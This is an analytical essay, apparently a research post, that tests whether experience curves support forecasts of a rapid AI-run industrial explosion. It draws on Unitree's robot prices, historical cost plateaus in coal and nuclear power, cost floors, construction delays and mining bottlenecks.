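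The product also changed. All five humanoids Unitree sold in 2023 were the full-size H1. The medium-sized G1 followed in 2024, and the 2025 sales also included the compact R1. The G1 now starts at 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) and the R1 Air at 29,900 yuan (about $4,300), while comparable foreign robots cost from $30,000 to over $130,000, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. For 2026, Deloitte assumes $14,000 to $18,000 for an industrial humanoid, and Unitree projected shipments of 10,000 to 20,000 robots, according to KrASIA's *Unitree targets IPO after revenue quadruples on robotics demand*. The 95% price difference between a 2023 H1 and a 2025 R1 Air is not a price cut on the same product, because they are different machines.

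Quadrupeds have a longer record and larger volumes:

| Period | Unitree quadrupeds sold | Average price (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,403 | 38,600 |
| 2024 | about 7,100 | 32,300 |
| January–September 2025 | 17,946 | 27,200 |

KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?* gives the 2025 price and the 15.8% fall used to calculate the 2024 row. Even this series is fragile. If the 2023 price was close to that of 2022, Unitree's revenue and unit totals imply an average of about 30,000 yuan for the whole of 2025. Robots sold in the last quarter must then have been much more expensive, probably because customers bought different models.

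Quadruped costs fell faster than prices, the reverse of what happened with humanoids. The gross margin on quadrupeds rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2025. 郑 reports that Unitree's finance chief credited better production processes and lower purchasing costs as volumes grew. This is some evidence that both experience and scale reduced costs, though it comes from a company presenting itself to investors.

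Denain and Rivière mention a far larger price difference, with Chinese quadrupeds selling for over 90% less than those of the American company Boston Dynamics. But this compares different companies' machines, so it can't be used as a point on a learning curve.

Competition could push prices down further without any learning. Unitree warns investors that weaker demand for rented robots could start a price war, and that carmakers and electronics companies are entering the market. Subsidies could also lower prices without learning. Unitree's one-off government grants were only 5.6 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, or 1.3% of revenue, but that figure leaves out regular subsidies and any help its suppliers or customers received. A subsidy lowers a robot's price without reducing the machinery and materials needed to build it, so it does not speed up robots building robots.

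### How the starting stock changes the exponent

Even a perfect cost series would need a figure for cumulative output, and for humanoids there are several candidates. Suppose experience alone explains the change in Unitree's humanoids between 2024 and 2025. The price fell by 36% and the production cost by 24%. The learning rate then depends on whose robots count as experience:

| Robots counted | Made by end of 2024 | Made by end of 2025 | Doublings | Learning rate from price | Learning rate from cost |
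|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree's humanoids | 415 | 5,632 | 3.8 | 11% | 7% |
| Recent humanoids worldwide | 5,300 | 21,300 | 2.0 | 20% | 13% |
| All humanoids, including companion robots | 100,000 | 116,000 | 0.2 | 88% | 72% |

The second row projects world output backwards from 16,000 in 2025, assuming it doubled every six months. The third row uses Forethought's upper limit for the number of humanoids ever made, which includes about 27,000 of SoftBank's Pepper robots.

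The same two years of data give values of n from a third to about 10, a wider range than Forethought's at both ends. The 20% in the middle row is close to the rate for solar panels only by coincidence, because it depends on the starting stock and on using price instead of cost.

No row is clearly right. Unitree learns most directly from its own robots, but its suppliers also learn from making parts for other companies. Companion robots probably taught the makers of walking robots very little, so the third row is the least convincing, though Forethought starts its carrying-capacity calculation from that count. A forecaster who fits the exponent with one starting stock and extrapolates from another will get the wrong answer even if Wright's law holds.

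This problem will shrink as manufacturers build more humanoids. Once the total number built has grown from one million to ten million, it will have doubled 3.3 times. Adding 100,000 old robots to both totals lowers that only to 3.2.

### Data that would give a usable curve

A better curve would start from the production cost of one model whose specification stayed the same. Unitree's G1 is a good candidate, since the company has built more than 10,000 of them, according to chinatechbite's *Unitree Going Public*. Unitree would have to publish the G1's production cost separately, along with any design changes. To compare different models, analysts would need to adjust for strength, battery life and durability, or measure the cost of an hour of useful work. The hourly cost would also include repairs, which a falling purchase price can hide.

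Components need their own experience curves, separate from the one for assembly labour. Unitree spent 68 million yuan on outsourced labour in 2025, mostly for assembly. That was about a tenth of its production costs, so even a steep labour curve would affect only a small part of a humanoid's cost. Most of the rest is parts and materials.

Companies that make robot parts gain experience from every customer. The humanoids made in 2025 used about 3% of the world's yearly output of planetary reducers. Doubling humanoid output would add only about 3% to reducer output and do little to make reducers cheaper, so a curve based on the number of humanoids could overstate the early savings. Humanoid production would affect reducer prices more once robot makers became the main customers. Outside shocks can also hide the savings from learning, as when memory chips became much more expensive in early 2026.

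With consistent data, the exponent could become clear fairly soon, because cumulative output doubles many times in a few years when growth is rapid. If cumulative output quadrupled every year and other causes moved the cost by about 10% a year, five yearly changes would give the exponent to within about 0.03. Years in which output stalled or jumped would be the most useful for separating the effect of volume from the effect of time. Unitree's revenue growth slowed from 333% in 2025 to 68% in the first quarter of 2026. If its costs keep falling at the same yearly pace despite slower growth in output, that would suggest the decline depends on time rather than volume.

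## Whether AI direction would change the curve, and how far the curve can run

The learning rates that forecasters apply to robots all come from industries that people ran. AI systems might learn more from each robot they build, in which case even Forethought's forecast could be too slow. But the forecast depends on costs continuing to fall through about 30 doublings of output, and some well-documented products stopped getting cheaper long before that.

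### Learning more from each robot

In the LessWrong discussion of the Forethought note, one reader argued that the learning rate should depend on how intelligent the learner is. A superintelligent AI would need fewer doublings of output to halve a cost, because it could learn faster, with fewer experiments and less hands-on practice. The reader's example was that modern engineers who know the physics can build a sound rope bridge on the first attempt, while earlier cultures might have needed about a thousand failures to reach the same design.

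Human-run factories also waste much of their experience. If one worker finds a better way to fit a cable, the others may never learn it. An AI system that recorded every robot at work could compare thousands of small variations and send the best one to every factory the same day. One of the note's authors said in the discussion that it assumes only plentiful AI labour at the level of top humans, so the forecast leaves out the advantage that stronger AI would have.

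The author who replied to the reader accepted that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each experiment and each robot, but expected this to shorten doubling times only once. If human-level intelligence could double the number of robots in a month once there were 100 billion robots, superintelligence could do so once there were 10 billion. After that, costs would fall by the same percentage per doubling as before.

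The algebra supports the author. If each robot teaches ten times as much, x robots give the experience of 10x robots, and

cost = B·(10x)^(−w) = 10^(−w)·B·x^(−w)

The exponent is still w, but cost is lower by a factor of 10^w at every level of output. That factor is 2.2 when n, the number of doublings of output that halve cost, is 3. The saving is the same as from 3.3 extra doublings, since 2^3.3 is about 10. A steeper slope instead adds to the saving at every doubling. The table shows the factor by which cost falls with a tenfold gain in learning and with a change in n from 3 to 2, which raises the learning rate from 21% to 29%.

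| Growth in cumulative output | Unchanged curve (n = 3) | Tenfold learning per robot (n = 3) | Steeper curve (n = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.2 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 4.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 100 | 215 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000-fold | 1,000 | 2,150 | 31,600 |

A one-time gain from tenfold learning would bring the explosion forward more than a steeper curve would, but growth on the steeper curve would eventually be much faster. With a one-year starting doubling time and Forethought's growth rule, the unchanged curve diverges after 4.3 years, the steeper curve after 2.9 and the curve with the one-time gain after 2.0. The one-time gain helps from the first day, when doublings are slowest. After a billionfold expansion, the doubling time would be 17 minutes on the steeper curve and four hours with the one-time gain.

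These figures assume that AI can also extract ten times as much from robots already built, perhaps by reanalysing old factory records. If it learns more only from new robots, the gain arrives over several doublings, and growth diverges after 2.3 years:

| Doubling of cumulative output | Fall in cost (n = 3, tenfold learning from new robots) |
|---|---|
| First | 55% |
| Second | 29% |
| Third | 24% |
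| Fourth | 22% |
| Later doublings | approaches 21% |

An analyst who measured the learning rate over the first two doublings would conclude that AI had made the curve much steeper. The analyst would need at least four or five doublings to see that the curve had shifted without getting steeper. The reader and the author ran into this problem when discussing car companies. Both expected the slope to differ between companies, but the author thought the difference would disappear over a large enough range of output.

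Better retention of experience would also be a one-time gain, and a smaller one when output is growing fast. In the best fit to the wartime labour data, about a third of experience survived after a year. If an industry loses experience at that rate while its output grows by 0.15 a year, perfect records would multiply its usable experience by about eight, which would halve the cost if n is 3. If output doubles every year, they would multiply usable experience by only 2.6, because most of the experience is recent.

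### Could AI make the slope steeper?

The author's main argument against a steeper slope was that it implies an ever-growing advantage per robot. With the numbers above, human-run factories would need 31,600 times as many robots to match the cost that AI-run factories on the steeper curve would reach after a billionfold expansion. The author asked why an advantage that starts at a factor of ten should grow to a thousand and beyond.

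The reader thought such ratios were normal, because they arise whenever engineers get something right on the first try that others would have found only by long trial and error. The author partly agreed, saying that the scientific method made people far better at learning from experiments and that a superintelligence might find equally large improvements in how to develop technology, giving a ratio of perhaps 10,000 to one. The gain could come all at once, or gradually, in which case it would look like a steeper curve.

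At n = 3, a ratio of 10,000 would lower costs 21.5-fold and cut a one-year doubling time to 17 days. So a fixed slope doesn't rule out a very fast start. But nobody in the discussion had evidence for the size of the ratio, and the factor of ten was also a guess.

What would have to change for the slope itself to change? *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) gives a possible answer in a simple model. A product consists of components, some of which affect one another. Each attempt at innovation alters one component and the others that depend on it, and the designer keeps the change only if it lowers their total cost. On average, cost then falls as a power of the number of attempts, with the exponent

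w = 1/(d·γ)

Here d is the design complexity, which in the simplest case is the number of components each attempt alters, and γ measures how hard a single component is to improve. If d is 3 and γ is 1, the exponent is a third, as in Forethought's middle case.

In this model, a designer who makes ten times as many attempts per robot, or who can discard nine bad ideas out of ten before testing them, gets the one-time gain but doesn't change the curve's slope. AI could steepen the curve by redesigning robots so that each alteration affected two components instead of three, which would lower n from 3 to 2. A good designer might plausibly attempt this, though parts that work independently may be heavier or more expensive. AI-run industry could also steepen the curve by making more attempts *per robot* as it grew, which requires research to expand faster than production.

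The model supports the author's view as a starting assumption, because in the model the difficulty comes from the product rather than the learner. The author made a similar argument, that experience curves are usually thought to flatten because a more complex technology takes more work to improve, not because people get worse at improving it. But the model describes random trial and error, so it is of little use for predicting the progress of a designer who understands why the last attempt failed.

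### A lower plateau

A third possibility from the discussion is that human engineers would reach a plateau that a superintelligence could pass. The analogy was to ten-year-olds running a robot company with their parents' money. The reader asked whether they would simply need to make ten times as many robots as Tesla to reach the same price. The author thought they might never make a working robot, or might stop learning while their price was still very high.

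This answers the objection about ever-growing ratios. If people could never get the cost of a robot below $10,000, they couldn't match an AI-run factory that made one for $5,000, however many robots they built. The reader also suggested firewood as a historical plateau. Its price probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years while production grew by orders of magnitude, until machines took over logging. This is a plausible guess about prehistory.

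A lower plateau would let AI-run factories stay on Forethought's curve after costs in human-run factories had levelled off, but it would not make robots cheaper than the curve predicts. The argument therefore supports the forecast's later doublings but gives no reason to expect the early ones sooner, and it assumes that experience curves can flatten.

### How far past curves have run

Forethought's carrying-capacity calculation covers a billionfold expansion, or about 30 doublings. Most products in the historical datasets went through far fewer. The median product that Lafond and colleagues studied took more than five years to double its cumulative output, so even a 39-year record at that pace would contain fewer than eight doublings. Cumulative output of solar panels has doubled about 22 times since 1976. Boeing's Plant No. 2 doubled its cumulative output of B-17s almost 13 times between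 the first plane and the last, and its productivity stopped improving before production ended.

Transistors are the exception. Their annual output grew roughly a billionfold between the late 1960s and the early 2000s, and they kept getting cheaper throughout. This shows that a curve can run as far as Forethought needs, but the fall in cost relied largely on miniaturisation, and a robot that lifts boxes can't be shrunk in the same way. Forethought's nanotechnology stage would achieve similar gains by shrinking the machines themselves. However, the carrying-capacity calculation is based on humanoids that each use as much power as a person, so it doesn't include any gain from smaller machines.

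Extending an eight-doubling record to 30 doublings assumes that the slope holds while output grows by another factor of four million. Long records show how that assumption can fail.

### Coal and nuclear power

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the cost of coal power in the United States from 1882 to 2006. After inflation, the cost fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970, to about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, then rose by 57% to almost 5 cents in 2006. A forecaster who extended the 1902–1970 trend to 2006 would have predicted about 0.9 cents.

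The fall in cost ended partly because engineers had used up the largest source of savings. The earliest coal plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. By the 1960s the average was about a third, and this improvement accounts for 55% of the fall in cost. It could not be repeated, because the steam cycle in current designs has a theoretical limit of about 46%, and losses in boilers, turbines and other equipment reduce that by roughly a third. Raising the average from 33% to 43% would cut fuel costs by only 23%, whereas the earlier gains had cut the fuel needed per kilowatt-hour by more than 90%.

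Once efficiency stopped rising, the cost of fuel depended mainly on the price of coal, which has fluctuated for 130 years without a clear trend. McNerney and colleagues suggest that commodity prices typically behave this way. If traders could reliably predict that coal would be much cheaper in future, they would trade on the prediction and change the price. They conclude that the cost of coal power has a fluctuating floor. Fuel and capital each made up a little under half of the cost by the end of the period, so more than half would have remained even if power stations had cost nothing to build.

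Construction costs had fallen more than fivefold by 1970, then doubled by 1987. New pollution rules were one cause. Sulfur scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%, together only about a fifth of the increase. The rules may also have raised costs indirectly by making plants more complex and slower to build. Smaller plants and falling construction productivity are other possible causes, but much of the rise remains unexplained.

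Nuclear power did worse, with its cost in Farmer and Lafond's data rising by about 14% a year even as cumulative output grew. Stricter safety requirements probably explain part of the rise. McNerney and colleagues warn that a cost trend may hold only while a product's performance criteria stay the same, and that new demands for safety or lower pollution can break it. Robots that work among people could easily face such demands once accidents happen.

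Robots will probably do better than power stations, because factories can make them in large numbers to a standard design and they don't burn a fuel that accounts for half their cost. The comparison with power stations is closer for the buildings, mines and power plants that a robot economy also needs. Construction is almost a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries, and the record of coal and nuclear plants is more relevant to it than that of solar panels.

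The coal plateau was also partly a choice. Average efficiency kept rising in Europe and Japan after it had stalled in the United States, even though some American plants had reached 40% in the 1960s. American utilities apparently stopped pursuing higher efficiency when the fuel savings no longer justified a more expensive plant. Better engineering could move that point, as the argument for a lower plateau assumes, but it could not remove the thermodynamic limit on efficiency.

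### Floors from materials and energy

Energy analysts have standard ways to keep an experience curve from projecting costs that fall to zero. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes models that set a minimum cost, on the grounds that materials and production will eventually limit how far costs can fall. It also describes models that give each component its own curve, so that overall learning slows as the components with slower learning come to make up most of the cost.

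*How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024), a study of battery costs, uses a version with a floor for each material:

cost = (A₀ − F₀)·(x/x₀)^(−b) + F

A₀ is the starting cost, F₀ the floor at the start, F the floor at the later date and b the learning exponent. Only the part of the cost above the floor falls with experience. The floor can change over time, for instance when a metal becomes cheaper.

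The next table applies this formula to robots, with a fixed floor, a starting doubling time of one year, n = 3 for the part above the floor, and Forethought's assumption that halving the cost doubles the growth rate.

| Floor, as a share of today's cost | Robot doubling time after a billionfold expansion | Years to get there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 hours | 4.3 |
| 1% | 4 days | 4.6 |
| 10% | 5 weeks | 6.9 |
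| 30% | 3.6 months | 12.0 |

A low floor greatly reduces the top speed but hardly delays the expansion. A floor of 1% makes the final doubling time 11 times as long but adds only about three months to the total. Early data would not reveal the floor, because with a floor of 10%, the first doubling lowers cost by 19%, compared with 21% without one. After ten doublings, though, each further doubling saves only 10%.

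Nobody knows how low the cost of a robot can fall. A figure in dollars may not help much, because robots that mined ore and ran smelters would change the price of metal. Energy gives a firmer limit. The LessWrong reader who estimated that industrial machinery takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram to make also estimated that a kilogram typically handles 1 to 10 watts of power. At those rates, machinery takes between four months and three years to handle as much energy as it takes to replace it. These figures are rough, partly because some come from engineering studies of self-copying factories on the Moon and asteroids, two of which largely ignore electronics.

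By the same arithmetic, a whole industrial system that copied itself in nine hours at 100 megajoules per kilogram would have to handle about 3,000 watts per kilogram, including its buildings and power supply. Experience could reduce the energy needed, but chemistry sets a minimum. Separating iron from its oxide takes about 7 megajoules per kilogram of metal, and aluminium takes about 30. If the average fell to 10 megajoules per kilogram, copying in nine hours would still require about 300 watts per kilogram, while copying in a week would require about 17, not far above the reader's current range. Energy limits are therefore strong evidence against doubling times of hours, but much weaker evidence against doubling times of weeks.

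Solar power would have to improve as well. The same reader said that thin-film panels take much less energy to make than panels with heavy glass. Another reader expected the savings to stop once panels became too fragile to survive a windstorm.

In response to worries about scarce materials, Forethought argues that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used resources more efficiently, replaced scarce ones or got better at mining. One author added that society has spent only a minority of its income on raw materials for the past few hundred years, which suggests that they were not a serious constraint.

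A reader pointed out that this evidence covers a limited range. The economy has grown by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude in 10,000 years, so a shortage that halted growth within the next tenfold expansion would be surprising. The reader thought such a shortage was less than 50% likely within the next thousandfold expansion, but would not be especially surprised by one. This seems right, since the history gives good support for the first few doublings and gradually less for later ones.

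New designs offer another way past a plateau. In the LessWrong exchange, the author expected curves to flatten near the limits of current technology until research produced the next technology. A robot with a different kind of joint could start a new curve, with a new floor and many early doublings that each require few units.

The new design may cost more at first. Ford's Model T followed Wright's law closely for about two decades, but the cars that replaced it performed better and cost more, as McNerney and colleagues point out. Each redesign also makes some existing equipment obsolete. That loss would matter less in a robot economy that doubles every few weeks than it did for Ford, since the existing equipment would soon be a small share of the total. The more serious uncertainty is whether a better design exists each time the old one can't be improved much further.

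### Lessons that take time to arrive

Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative output, so it gives the same cost for the millionth robot whether factories take ten years or ten days to reach it. That is reasonable for mistakes that show up on the assembly line but wrong for a bearing that wears out after a year, because nobody can learn from the failure until it happens.

Fast growth makes this worse because nearly all the robots are then new. If output doubles every year, half of all the robots ever made are at least a year old. If it doubles every month, only 1 in 4,096 is. If it doubled every week for a year or more, even Forethought's 10^14 robots would probably not include one that had run for a year.

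If every lesson takes a year to lower costs, today's growth rate depends on the number of robots a year ago. With n = 3 and a one-year starting doubling time, a billionfold expansion then takes 7.2 years, compared with 4.3 without the delay, and the final doubling time is 12 days instead of nine hours. Growth still accelerates, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date, because lessons from robots made in the last year haven't yet lowered costs.

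This exaggerates the problem, since many lessons take only hours to learn. But some lessons besides durability are also slow to learn. A LessWrong reader noted that real factories depend on unwritten knowledge, such as which machine needs a screw tightened before use, and that even a superintelligence would have to collect it on the job. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* also describes how accelerated deployment can temporarily reduce the gains from learning before the learning rate recovers. These delays add to the time that Denain and Rivière allow for building factories.

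Testing many robots in parallel solves part of the problem. If a fault strikes at random about once in 10,000 hours of operation, 10,000 robots will probably reveal it within an hour or two. But if a gear wears through after 10,000 hours, all of them will seem fine for the first year. Running them day and night helps somewhat, because it fits five years of eight-hour shifts into 20 months. Engineers can shorten the test further with extra heat or heavier loads, but they have to know how those conditions relate to normal wear.

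Simulation could replace some of these tests, and AI would probably make it much better. But simulations still need real measurements to start from, especially for new materials whose ageing no one has observed. One LessWrong reader thought that simulations good enough to avoid most real experiments might require far more computing power than exists, in which case industry would have to expand first. Another replied that even crude nanotechnology could run a billion physical experiments at once, which would make the computing unnecessary. That would help find designs that work, but experiments lasting a day would still show only a day of wear, however many ran at once.

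The best reply follows from Binder's case for disposable equipment, which is that a fast-growing economy has less need for durable machines. If the number of robots doubles every month, a robot that fails after a year has already helped to build thousands of others, and its loss hardly affects the total. Factories could accept robots with short lives and skip the long tests. The dangerous faults are those that appear after about one or two doubling times. If a battery defect takes two months to cause fires, then at that growth rate three quarters of all robots will be less than two months old when the first fires start, and they may have the same battery.

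## Whether cheaper robots mean proportionally faster growth

Lower costs speed up an industrial explosion only if they let existing machines reproduce faster. Forethought assumes that the growth rate doubles every time the cost of a robot halves. Its forecast of doubling times of days or hours depends on this assumption, which an experience curve doesn't test.

### When half the cost means twice the growth

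Suppose an economy consists only of machines that make machines. Each one works 8,000 hours a year, and making a new one takes 8,000 machine-hours, including the mining and smelting. Every machine then adds one machine a year, a growth rate of 100%. If experience cuts the work to 4,000 hours, every machine adds two a year, and the growth rate doubles. (Wear makes the gain slightly larger. If a tenth of the machines break down each year, growth rises from 90% to 190%.)

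This works because the saving applies to every kind of machine, new machines start work immediately, and inputs are measured in machine-hours. Dollar prices are a poor substitute for machine-hours. If the price of robots halves, a factory pays half as much for each new robot, but the robots it makes are also worth half as much, and it makes no more of them than before. The price of Unitree's humanoids fell much faster than their production cost, and the extra fall doesn't affect how fast robots could build robots. Production costs can mislead too, since a manufacturer that replaces workers with machinery may spend less per unit but tie up more capital.

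### Components that learn at different rates

The parts of a product don't all follow the same curve. Ferioli, Schoots and van der Zwaan (2009), in *Use and limitations of learning curves for energy technology policy*, describe a simple case in which a share α of the starting cost C₀ falls with experience and the rest never changes:

cost = C₀·[α·(x/x₀)^(−w) + (1 − α)]

It is hard to tell at first from an ordinary experience curve whether part of a product's cost isn't falling. Ferioli and colleagues generated costs for an imaginary product in which 60% of the initial cost had a learning rate of 19% and the other 40% stayed fixed. A straight line on logarithmic axes fitted the total cost well over a thousandfold increase in cumulative production, with an apparent learning rate of 7%.

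Ferioli and colleagues found the same ambiguity in gas turbine prices. A single curve with a learning rate of 13% accounted for 95% of the variation. A two-part curve, with a learning rate of 24% for four fifths of the cost and none for the rest, accounted for 97%. Both curves put the price at about a quarter of its starting level after a thousandfold expansion. After a millionfold expansion, the single curve gives 6% of the starting price and the two-part curve 20%. They chose the four-fifths share because it fitted the data best, without examining what turbines are made of. The turbine data are therefore consistent with part of the cost being fixed, but don't prove it.

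The next table applies the same split to all the capital a robot economy needs, including buildings and power supply. It assumes that n (doublings per halving) is 3 for the 80% of capital whose cost falls with experience, and the starting doubling time is one year.

| Growth in cumulative output | Fall in cost if everything learns | Fall in cost if 20% doesn't learn | Share of remaining cost that doesn't learn | Doubling time if 20% doesn't learn |
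|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 35% | 6.9 months |
| 100-fold | 4.6-fold | 2.7-fold | 54% | 4.5 months |
| 1,000-fold | 10-fold | 3.6-fold | 71% | 3.4 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 100-fold | 4.8-fold | 96% | 2.5 months |

The growth rate can rise at most fivefold, so the doubling time can't fall below 2.4 months. The arithmetic is the same as for a minimum robot price, but here the fixed cost can lie entirely outside the robot, so the limit would hold even if robots became free.

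A part that gets cheaper slowly can have a similar effect to one that never gets cheaper. In the fuller version of the model in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, components differ in how many others they affect. Engineers can improve a component by altering it or another component that affects it, and the easiest route determines how fast it improves in the long run. The slowest component to improve eventually determines how fast the whole product gets cheaper. In one simulated design, the easiest way to improve the slowest component meant altering four components at once, while the next slowest needed only two. The slowest component came to dominate the product's total cost, which stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, because improvements to that component were rare but large.

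If components are only moderately hard to improve (γ = 1 in the model), those two have n values of 4 and 2. Suppose the slow one (n = 4) starts at 20% of the cost and the fast one (n = 2) at 80%. The slow one's share rises to 58% after a thousandfold expansion and 89% after a millionfold expansion. A forecaster who measured n early would get a figure close to 2, but the later doublings would follow a curve with n close to 4.

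Replacing an expensive component can restart a decline in cost, according to Ferioli and colleagues, who point out that the high cost of crystalline silicon encouraged research on thin-film solar panels. A whole system can also have a higher learning rate than its parts. In a small sample of learning curves from a wind-power study by Neij and colleagues, the learning rate averaged 7% for making turbines, 9% for turbines including installation, and about 13% for the electricity they produced. A better blade may cost more but produce cheaper electricity. Similarly, a more expensive robot could speed up growth if it built factories much faster.

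### What a study of hydrogen plants adds

Water electrolysis plants, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, combine factory-made equipment with large construction projects, as a robot economy would. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, assume a learning rate of 20% for the stack, the mass-produced core of the plant. They assume 10% for the supporting equipment and for engineering and construction, which together make up most of the capital cost. They base these rates on experience in other industries because electrolysis is too new to have reliable rates of its own. If the stack started at 40% of the cost (an invented share), a thousandfold expansion would cut the cost of stacks by a factor of nine, but the cost of whole plants by only a factor of four.

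The forecast also depends heavily on which earlier production counts as experience. The installed base of electrolysers is about 24 gigawatts, nearly all of an older type. Only about 1 gigawatt uses proton exchange membrane (PEM) stacks. Atouife and Jenkins calculate that Western PEM stacks would reach $100 per kilowatt after 287 gigawatts of deployment if only PEM stacks counted as experience, and after 6,180 gigawatts if all types counted. The learning rate is 20% in both cases, but doubling a larger base takes more production. Robot economies would have the same difficulty with steel, cement and cables, which manufacturers have already made in enormous quantities.

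Experience with construction may also stay in the country where builders gained it. Atouife and Jenkins estimate that if learning were entirely local, the United States would need to deploy about 54 gigawatts itself to bring its non-stack costs down to $1,000 per kilowatt. If learning were global, the same reduction would take about 189 gigawatts worldwide. AI could make more of this learning global, since the same system could manage sites in many countries, but permits and ground conditions would still differ from place to place.

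### Growth with construction delays

Even if all capital gets cheaper together, it can't contribute to growth until it starts working. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats this as a fixed delay between making a capital good and using it. With a single industry and a delay of L years, the capital that starts work today comes from the output of L years ago, when an economy growing at rate g was smaller by a factor of e^(gL). If a is the growth rate without any delay, then

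g·e^(gL) = a

A fall in cost raises a in proportion, but g rises by less:

| Fall in cost | Doubling time with no delay | With a 3-month delay | With a 1-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 14 months | 19 months |
| 10-fold | 1.2 months | 2.6 months | 5.5 months |
| 100-fold | 4 days | 30 days | 2.7 months |
| 1,000-fold | 9 hours | 17 days | 7 weeks |

With a one-year average delay, which corresponds to a construction time of about two years, the first halving of cost raises growth by 56% instead of 100%. A 1% rise in a raises the growth rate g by 1/(1 + gL) percent, where L is the average delay. Growth therefore rises nearly in proportion to cost reductions when the delay is short compared with the doubling time, but less than proportionally as the economy speeds up.

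In Forethought's middle case (n = 3 and a starting value of a that gives yearly doubling), a billionfold expansion takes 4.3 years without delays. It takes about 8 years with a three-month delay and about 15 with a one-year delay, and with these delays growth no longer becomes infinite at a finite date. Cheaper capital still makes a large difference, since the same expansion would take 47 years with a one-year delay and no learning.

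Delays could raise costs far more in a fast-growing economy than they do now. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year delay adds about 10% to the effective cost of capital, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In an economy growing at 80% a year, the same delay would multiply the effective cost of capital by about five. An experience curve fitted to data from a slow-growing economy leaves out nearly all of this increase.

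Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly. This is consistent with the table because they were testing whether growth would exceed 30% a year, and at 30% a one-year delay raises the capital requirement by only 35%. They also spread each investment's effects over time, so some begin immediately. In the one-industry model, this replaces e^(gL) with 1 + gL. With an average delay of one year, a tenfold fall in cost then gives a doubling time of 3.8 months instead of 5.5. Their version suits an economy that buys many kinds of equipment, but it fits a single factory less well because a factory can't open until its last essential part is in place.

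### Factories, power supply and mines

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, buildings and other structures make up about 49% of capital. If they never got cheaper, growth could at most roughly double, even if everything else became free. Using robots to construct them wouldn't remove this limit, because labour is already free or very cheap in the calculation. Any further savings would have to come from using less material and machinery per building.

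The rising construction costs of coal and nuclear plants are a reason to doubt that robot factories will quickly become cheaper to build, although Atouife and Jenkins cite South Korea as evidence that a country can learn to build reactors more cheaply. Robot factories are simpler than reactors, and builders could repeat one design many times, so factory costs will probably fall faster. The machinery inside the factories more closely resembles the mass-produced goods for which experience curves have worked well.

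Robots need power, and its cost depends on more than how much capacity has been built. A review by Samadi of 67 studies, described in Haas (2022), found that the cost of renewable power falls substantially as capacity grows, though material prices and stricter safety and environmental rules also affect the cost of energy technologies. Solar modules now make up a much smaller share of the cost of a solar installation than they once did, and *A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies* warns that applying the modules' rate of decline to the whole installation will probably give a wrong forecast. A robot economy that ran on solar power would also need land, cables and storage.

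Mines are the hardest case because depletion works against learning. Ferioli and colleagues note that oil companies became much better at finding oil, with methods such as three-dimensional seismic surveys, yet oil prices didn't fall accordingly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper mining would need twice as much capital per tonne in an economy five times today's size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times the size. Over the tenfold expansion, capital per tonne would rise by an average of about 43% each time the economy doubled, whereas an experience curve would show a decrease.

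Binder argues that this hardly matters because mining is only about 1% of output. His model supports that claim for metals. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, growth with round-the-clock production would fall only from 79% to 75% a year. Oil and gas matter more, and a tenfold increase in their capital needs would cut growth to 41%.

However, these figures hold the rest of technology fixed. If 1% of the capital never gets cheaper and everything else becomes 100 times cheaper, that 1% becomes about half of the total cost, and growth rises about 50-fold instead of 100-fold. Mining's small share of today's costs is therefore a good reason to ignore it in the first few doublings, but not in Forethought's later ones.

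### Can robots move to the bottleneck?

A LessWrong reader objected that the Forethought note ignored Amdahl's law and the basic economics of production. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, holds that the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits the speed of the whole. The reader argued that robots would make labour cheap but would still need land, energy and raw materials, whose prices would rise sharply. The reader also argued that interest rates would rise, making it hard to finance mines that take years to open.

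Davidson replied that the estimate of the starting speed already includes the cost of resources, because it compares the value of physical capital with everything that capital produces. If mines were scarce, more robots could work on opening them. Owners could also respond to high interest rates by building shorter-lived capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion* similarly argues, in a reply to a comment, that a larger computer chip industry can make up for long lead times.

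How well reassignment works depends on how fast the economy is growing. Suppose 1% of the capital takes three years to start producing and the rest starts immediately. If the economy would otherwise double every year, the slow 1% needs about 7% of all investment. Davidson's reply is convincing at this growth rate, because the doubling time lengthens only from 12 months to 12.7.

But if all costs fall tenfold, the doubling time is 4.5 months instead of 1.2 months, because the slow 1% then absorbs almost three quarters of all investment. If costs fall a hundredfold, the doubling time is 3.2 months instead of 4 days. No matter how many mines robots can start today, the ones that the economy needs now had to be started earlier.

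Shorter-lived capital would help where durability is expensive. It would help less with foundations and power lines. A foundation has to carry the same load even if the building stands for only two years, and a power line needs enough metal to carry the current.

Forethought also points out that the first robots wouldn't need new factories, because companies could redirect existing plants and machinery to making them. The technology would probably have improved by the time new factories were needed. During this period, cheaper robots could mean almost proportionally faster growth in the number of robots, at least until specialised parts such as reducers ran short. The growth of the whole industrial system would speed up much less, because robots are a small part of what it has to build.

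Some historical evidence suggests that cheap, capable machines don't speed up growth much when other things hold it back. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if machines had kept improving at their actual pace on the tasks they already did. Most of the gain came from using machines for more tasks, because slower tasks limited the benefit of better machines on the same tasks. They call their numbers very preliminary.

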